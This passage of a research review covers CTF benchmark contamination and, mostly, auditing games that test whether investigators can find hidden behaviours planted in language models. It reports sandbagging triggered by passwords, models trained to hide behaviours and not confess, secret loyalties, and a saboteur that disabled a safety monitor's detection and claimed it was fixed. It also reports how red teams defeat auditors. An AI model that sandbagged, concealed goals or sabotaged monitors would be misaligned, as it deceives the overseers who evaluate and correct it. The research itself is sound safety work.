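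Memorisation is harder to prove. Lee and colleagues told the agent not to use any prior knowledge of the task, and its successes fell from 49 to 35 in 360 attempts. Some of that drop could be chance, and the instruction may also have discouraged the agent from using legitimate knowledge. They also entered agents in five live contests in 2025, before any write-ups existed. The agents solved 6.3 per cent of those tasks, compared with 14.4 per cent on NYU CTF Bench. The live tasks may have been harder, so this gap doesn't measure memorisation either. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind those of late 2026.

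*AICrypto* (2025) found no sign that published solutions helped models with cryptography tasks. Of its 150 CTF tasks, 85 had official solutions online, and models tended to do worse on those than on the other 65. This is some evidence against memorisation, but organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to difficult tasks, and players may have published their own solutions to the tasks without official ones.

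Some developers now train on this material deliberately. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes agents trained mainly on CTF write-ups, which are useful because they record dead ends as well as the final solution. It warns that training and test tasks may come from the same contests and calls for standard rules to keep them separate.

### How contests have responded to AI players

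AI has also changed what the contests measure among people, since a high place may now reflect a team's software and budget as much as its members' skill. At DiceCTF 2026, teams that were first to solve several medium-difficulty tasks credited their AI agents. At another event, an agent solved a task and submitted the flag before its player realised he had won. One team reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI models during a European contest in October 2025.

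Players disagree about whether using AI is cheating. Macaulay and colleagues argue that it depends on what a contest is for, and that organisers rarely say. AI is a legitimate tool if the aim is to find the fastest way to a flag, but it defeats the purpose if the aim is to train people or identify talent. Many organisers have avoided taking a position, partly because they can't easily enforce a rule online.

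Other organisers underestimate the problem. Those running one beginners' contest told the researchers that the contest needed no AI policy because language models were not much help. Afterwards, the researchers ran an agent on the same contest, and it solved 20 tasks in under ten minutes.

The three Insomni'hack tasks that the top team did not solve with AI suggest how organisers can still limit its use. One involved about eight gigabytes of data, which the organisers had to hand out physically. Another was a video game on a real console, and the third required players to trick the organisers in person. Such tasks keep software out for now, but they test different skills from tasks such as breaking a cipher.

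Macaulay and colleagues propose separate divisions for different levels of AI use, tasks that are hard for AI, a code of conduct, and activity logs that organisers would use as a reason to investigate rather than as proof. They have not tested these measures together, and they interviewed only three people. They also think the methods for interpreting the logs are immature.

### Secret tests and fresh tasks

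Keeping the test secret is the oldest remedy, and IARPA used it in TrojAI by running the detectors itself on models that no contestant had seen. Secrecy stops contestants from looking up the answers, but it doesn't remove artefacts. The 1999 intrusion test was blind, yet Mahoney and Chan could use the first two weeks of data to pick bytes that looked useful for detecting attacks. Nearly all of these worked on the test weeks too, because the same simulation had produced both. Secrecy can also hide a test's flaws. Mahoney and Chan found the artefacts only because the laboratory had released its data.

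Fresh tasks deal with leaks more directly, and they are necessary with human auditors, who cannot replay a game once they know its secret. Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to test agents in live CTFs, of which there are hundreds a year. All the agents share one team account so that they do not fill the scoreboard. The system submits only the first correct flag for each task to the contest and checks later ones itself, so every agent can work on the task as if no other agent had solved it.

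No two contests are equally hard. If one model solves 10 per cent of the tasks in March and another solves 15 per cent in June, the second may just have had an easier contest. Entering both in the same contest solves this, but nobody can repeat the comparison fairly with a later model once the write-ups are out. Cybench uses a fixed suite of tasks that were recent when chosen, which helps only until developers train new models on newer data.

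### Retirement dates and generated tasks

With a retirement date, researchers would at least know when to stop relying on a test. McHugh expected evaluations of commercial detectors to become obsolete within months because the products changed so quickly. There is little direct evidence on how well retirement dates work, but the intrusion data had none, and researchers kept using it long after its main flaws were public, partly because they needed to compare new methods' scores with older ones. A date is unlikely to help unless somebody also pays for a replacement. Mahoney and Chan kept the DARPA data because it had been expensive to produce.

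Tasks can also break. Lee and colleagues found faults in 26 of the NYU CTF Bench tasks, including missing files and incomplete materials, so a benchmark needs maintenance even if its answers stay secret.

A program can generate an unlimited supply of tasks, but they may all share artefacts of the way it generates them. The DARPA traffic had artefacts because of how the laboratory's programs generated it. More weeks of traffic from the same scripts and machines would have had the same small set of visitors and the same telltale counters. Mahoney and Chan removed many of these clues by mixing in real traffic, but this did not work for features that were missing from the real data. They could not release the university's traffic for privacy reasons, so other researchers could repeat only part of the test.

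A more modest approach is to rewrite existing material. *AICrypto* rewrote its multiple-choice questions, then searched the web for similar text and found substantial overlap for at most 12 of 135. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge similarly based their planted flaws on old ones. The resulting flaws were new but, as the fuzzer's results showed, not necessarily hard.

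## Auditing games with AI investigators, compared with the earlier record

Human auditors cannot replay an auditing game, and good ones are so scarce and differ so much in skill that researchers cannot recruit enough of them to measure whether a new tool helps. An AI investigator can repeat the same audit hundreds of times, so researchers can compare its success rate with and without the tool. This makes the auditing game a reusable benchmark, with the weaknesses of earlier reusable benchmarks.

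### Anthropic's three agents

In July 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's original auditing game to an AI investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The investigator won 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. A single investigator tended to stick to its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

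They also built an agent that writes tests for a behaviour a researcher has named. In 88 per cent of runs, its tests distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A red-teaming agent had the harder job of finding worrying behaviour without being told what to look for. It held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts. Anthropic used this agent on Claude 4 before release and included some of its findings in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

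Bricken and colleagues had only one game, so they both developed and tested the investigator on it. They took precautions against overfitting, but warn that the results may be unrepresentative. IARPA avoided this problem in TrojAI by testing detectors on models that no contestant had seen.

### 56 models and one investigator

*AuditBench*, published in February 2026, has many more targets. Each of its 14 hidden behaviours appears in four models, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behaviour from transcripts and two from synthetic documents. In each pair, one model had mild training against confession and the other had the strict version, which also penalised the original confessions.

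This training reduced confessions most in the models that had learned from documents. According to the March 2026 announcement of *AuditBench*, these models confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts before the training and about 2 per cent after the strict version. For models that had learned from transcripts, the rate fell from about 9 to about 1 per cent.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it knew that the target had a planted behaviour. After writing 25,000 tokens, not counting the output of its tools, it had to submit ten guesses. Another language model compared these with the true behaviour, and one match was enough to win. The researchers ran 16 audits of every target with each of 13 sets of tools, or more than 11,600 audits.

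| Tools available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |

In text completion, the target continues raw text without the markers that separate a user's messages from an assistant's. The training against confession took place in conversations, so it may have less effect on raw text. In user sampling, the target writes the user's message instead of its own. "Scaffolded" means that a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, instead of the investigator writing each one, and the investigator receives all the results.

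User sampling worked well on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this behaviour by chatting with it. When the model was made to write users' messages, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training data had. The investigator then checked how the model treated such people and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 audits of the transcript-trained version.

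### The effect of the planting method

The 58 per cent average combines very different results for the two ways of planting a behaviour. On document-trained models, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of audits after mild training against confession and 82.6 per cent after strict training. Gains were much smaller on transcript-trained models. On those that also had strict training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

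Text completion probably works so well on document-trained models because they learned their behaviour by predicting ordinary text, which is also the task the tool gives them. A model that acquired a fault another way may not have this weakness. The researchers do not know which of their training methods best resembles how a future model might go wrong, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

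Tool development may also have led to overfitting. The researchers tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, which together covered six of the 14 behaviours, and included the same models in the final results. They used these models to choose settings for the interpretability tools, such as how strongly to steer a model or which autoencoder features to discard as noise. All 12 had mild training against confession.

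The interpretability tools did best on models like those used in development. For document-trained models with mild training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On strictly trained models, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but so would a real difference in difficulty, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The paper gives results for every model, so a reader can recalculate the averages without the six behaviours used in development. Reuse of the development models can't explain why interpretability tools did worse than scaffolded prompting, since that reuse would have helped the tools.

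Planting also left an accidental clue, as it had in several trojan contests. The researchers scanned 11,060 audit transcripts and found that some models continued past the end of an answer to write the user's reply. Of the 2,240 affected transcripts, 2,235 came from strictly trained models, so an auditor could have used the flaw to recognise a tampered model without learning what it was hiding. About 11 per cent of the strict training examples had mistakenly included a user's message as the desired answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the rate fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent of responses.

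### The tool-to-agent gap

Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. They found it by testing each tool separately, asking a language model whether the tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour, and comparing the result with the investigator's success rate.

Part of the gap arose because the investigator never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the audits where it was available. When it had prefilling, it often made the target start with words the target would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

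Other tools drew the investigator away from better methods. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those that didn't. Half of those that read the summaries spent their questions on ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Petri still helped with behaviours that take several messages to appear. With its summaries, the investigator recognised the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without them. But its successes with a model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37. Steering towards honesty made some models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed up these false confessions.

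The investigator sometimes guessed wrong even when it had a clear clue. One model wrote programs that passed only the specific tests it could see. The autoencoder returned features about the input format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Petri described another model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, and the investigator mistook it for flattery.

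The gap is a reason not to judge a tool by its output alone. It may shrink as investigators improve, since a more capable agent might do as well with plain text completion as with the scaffolded version.

### Five models, two of them sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. A model that sandbags on a test of dangerous skills might be given fewer safeguards than it needs. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic reported a sandbagging game in which people played both sides. A red team of three or four people gave five models, along with their scores on several tests, to a blue team of the same size. The blue team had to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

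Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, imitated the answers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama unless a password came first. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks from InterCode-CTF. The equivalent of a password for Oak was a list of available tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four, which made it perform at full ability.

The other three models were harmless but odd. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes changed language in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a copy of the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. Oak shared Baobab's double negatives, so the blue team could not use odd behaviour to tell whether a model was harmless.

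To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90 per cent to both sandbagging models and at most 50 per cent to the other three, with understandable evidence. It had 160 person-hours for a first phase in which it could not train the models. At the end it was right about only one of the five. It gave each harmless model a probability above 90 per cent and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbagging models. The team may have exaggerated its confidence because the rules required such high probabilities.

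The blue team read transcripts with help from AI agents, but Cedar had learned to copy a weaker model, so its mistakes looked honest. The agents also found harmless models suspicious. One agent thought Baobab's score of 49.9 per cent on a science test might be deliberate because it was so close to half.

The team also tried different prompts, expecting sandbaggers to improve more than honest models. Some harmless models improved more than Cedar did, even with irrelevant prompts. The blue team was 95 per cent sure that Yew was sandbagging, because it expected a larger model to do better. Yew was a padded copy of the small Llama, which the team had as a trusted model for comparison.

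Linear probes for deception gave the best evidence in this phase. The probes scored Cedar high on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's and Oak's double negatives. The blue team had no good way to correct for this and did not trust the probes enough to act on their results.

In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could finetune the models. It trained each model on a single correct answer to a test question and measured the improvement, but ran out of time for Yew. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team correctly changed its verdict. It also cleared Maple. But it did not get to the capture-the-flag tasks either, and it wrongly cleared Oak, which it had previously suspected. In the end, two of its five verdicts were correct, one fewer than if it had called every model harmless.

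After the game, the researchers found that the same method would have raised Oak's score on the capture-the-flag tasks by about 35 percentage points. Training on one example restored both sandbaggers to full performance on every test where they had been holding back. It sometimes improved honest models too, raising Baobab's score on the science test by ten points, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

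Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train a model on correct answers to the test before measuring its abilities, whether or not they suspect it of sandbagging. The same training also works if the model underperforms only because it lacks practice. The method has limits. Perfect answers to open-ended research tasks are hard to write, and a model that recognises training might perform well there and sandbag elsewhere. A model that developed sandbagging on its own may also resist training better than one built to underperform unless given a password. The researchers call for more work on these problems and on detection.

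### Pairs of models and the value of a hint

False alarms are less of a problem if an auditor knows that exactly one of two models is bad. Balappanawar and colleagues used this design in the six rounds of *Who's the Evil Twin?*. Their red team supplied pairs of models that did almost equally well on ordinary tasks, along with optional hints for the blue team.

The opening round used small image classifiers, and the bad twin labelled any picture with a red triangle in the corner as a truck. The most successful method made small changes to ordinary images and measured how badly each model performed on them. It identified the bad twin 82 per cent of the time without a hint. After a hint that the poisoned training data contained too many trucks, the blue team looked only at trucks, and its accuracy rose to 100 per cent. The team still could not reconstruct the triangle. Several other methods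 had accuracy close to chance.

In a later round, a chatbot had hidden instructions about its user. Without any hint, the blue team tricked it into writing out its private reasoning, which revealed the full instructions. Hints mattered much more when the red team had changed the model's weights. One bad twin made up cures for incurable diseases. A hint suggested asking for a story about a person with cancer, and the bad twin was more likely than its counterpart to write a happy ending. Another bad twin had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. The blue team discovered this only after very strong hints, by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to various book titles.

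The medical round also had an unintended clue. The red team had finetuned one twin with LoRA, which adds small extra layers to a model, and had left those layers in place, so anyone who inspected the two models could see which one had them. The red team changed its method in later rounds. The leftover training counter in the 2022 trojan challenge was the same kind of mistake.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) also found that success depended on prior information. Its researchers trained models to serve one party secretly. Neither Petri nor simpler prompting methods detected this until the auditor knew which party it was. Even an auditor who knew both the party and the situation that activated the loyalty could be misled. In that test, the smallest trained model behaved loyally in 40 per cent of conversations, but a model of the same size without this training seemed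 loyal in 70 per cent.

Hints make a game playable, but a score obtained with them is weak evidence of how an unaided audit would go. The 2023 trojan challenge had the same limitation, because contestants received the complete list of texts that the trojans would produce.

### Anthropic's test of its own audits

Anthropic examines each new Claude model before release and publishes the findings in the model's system card. In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues reported a game that tested a lighter version of this process. The red team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one of them made the monitor's detection functions return empty results and said it was working again. Two other versions were benign.

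Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman had two hours to examine the results, a job he also does in Anthropic's real audits, and he classified all five models correctly. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing so.

Without Bowman, the automated auditor would have caught only one saboteur. It nearly always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but this information did not reach the overall report. The average scores did not help either, because the benign models also misbehaved in various ways. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. The investigator in AuditBench also overlooked good evidence in its tools' output.

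The benign models behaved worse than the versions of Claude that Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. But the red team had not trained the saboteurs to hide, which made the task easier. The game therefore supports Anthropic's claim that its audits would catch an open saboteur, but it doesn't test the audits against a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being audited.

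### Red teams that know the auditor's methods

None of these games lets the red team study a finished audit and then retrain its model to defeat it, a test that researchers on adversarial inputs now expect. The sandbagging game came closest, because it held a trial with simpler models before the main game. In the trial, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. Some of the trial models had learned to sandbag from examples written under instructions to do badly, and their mistakes sometimes looked deliberate. For the main game, the red team trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model instead. It also added the double negatives because it had seen them confuse probes before.

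The change in the blue team's results from one game to the next shows how much a red team can gain by adapting even once. The red team could have gone further if the rules had allowed it to train models directly against probes or other tools for inspecting the network's internals.

AuditBench's models were trained to resist direct questions and prefilled confessions, but not text completion, the most successful tool. Text completion's high score on document-trained models therefore shows only how well it works on models that weren't trained to resist it. Training can defeat similar methods. Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from the original auditing game on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Anthropic's version had sometimes revealed its hidden objective when it wrote the user's messages or continued a third-person account. The replica almost never did, even though it was trained only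 against confessing in ordinary conversation.

The replica still contained one internal clue, a single autoencoder feature that became active when the model exploited several different biases, such as adding needless decimal places or recommending films. The same feature became active when the model read the documents describing those biases. The autoencoder was trained on the ordinary Llama, so an auditor would not need to train a new one. But Sheshadri and colleagues did not hold an auditing game, so they do not know whether a team would have noticed the feature among thousands of others.

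The auditor can adapt as well. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained an ordinary Llama model on the answers that AuditBench's models gave to everyday requests, hoping that this copy would pick up the hidden behaviour sooner than the habit of concealing it. With the most direct of three prompts, the copies confessed 65 per cent of the time at their peak, compared with 22 per cent for the originals. A blind auditor shown three answers named at least the topic of the behaviour in 78 per cent of attempts for the copies and 38 per cent for the originals. The gains were much smaller for models that had been strictly trained not to confess.

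### What public release does to a game

The AuditBench models, their training data and the list of behaviours are public. The Llama replica of the original game's model and its training documents are also public. Researchers elsewhere can now test their own tools on the same targets, which was impossible while the only model belonged to Anthropic. However, because the behaviours are published, future investigators may have read about them before an audit begins.

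AuditBench is especially vulnerable to an investigator that has memorised its list of behaviours, because there are only 14 and the investigator has ten guesses. Submitting any ten would win 71 per cent of the time without questioning the model, which is more than the best tool achieved. The targets also play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, a name that a newer investigator might have seen in training. This does not affect the original results, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained before the benchmark's release. Prasanna and colleagues note that their auditor's knowledge also ends before the release. Anyone who repeats these tests with a current model will need to check for memorisation, for example by asking the model to guess the behaviour before the audit begins.

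Researchers already use different parts of the collection. Prasanna and colleagues tested only document-trained Llama models, because these seem to know about their own behaviour. Kane and colleagues tested seven transcript-trained Qwen models with strict training against confession, chosen because they showed their behaviour clearly. Each method succeeded on its chosen models, but the studies shared no models, so their results cannot show which method is better. Intrusion-detection researchers had similar trouble comparing results when they drew their test records from different parts of the KDD data.

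### Where the evidence is thin

The games with human auditors are very small. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models, including the trial, and they say this is too few to estimate how often any method works. Anthropic's sabotage game had one auditor, who knew the company's methods well. *Who's the Evil Twin?* used models with at most seven billion parameters, and several of its rounds on language models had only one pair.

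AuditBench has far more audits, but they cover only 14 behaviours, some easy to find and others nearly impossible. Repeating an audit 16 times gives a more precise success rate for that model, but it doesn't show how the investigator would do on a new behaviour. None of the 56 models is clean and wrong guesses are not penalised, so an investigator could achieve a 58 per cent success rate even if it would report a hidden behaviour in every model it examined. The sandbagging game suggests that such false positives are a serious risk.

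The investigator's instructions can also change the result. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, and a panel of models graded the behaviour from 1 to 10. When the auditor could read records of the target's earlier cheating, the average score for one pair of auditor and target rose from 1.7 to 6.1. A short summary of the test behind those records, given alone, caused most of this increase. Giving the auditor a real codebase, which other researchers had recommended to make audits more realistic, lowered another pair's score from 4.8 to 1.3. The target models did not change, so a developer could get a reassuring or an alarming score by changing what the auditor reads.

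Few studies check whether a method that finds planted behaviours also finds natural ones. Kane and colleagues did so for their limited finetuning method. Other researchers had found prompts that made one Qwen model claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5 per cent of the adjustable weights on examples of each behaviour, the model reached 64 per cent of its fully trained level for the false claims and zero for the other two. The method can only test for behaviours an auditor already suspects, and Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

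Almost all these games also plant the fault in the model being audited. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), the auditors instead read the record of a whole research project and had to decide whether the researcher had sabotaged it.
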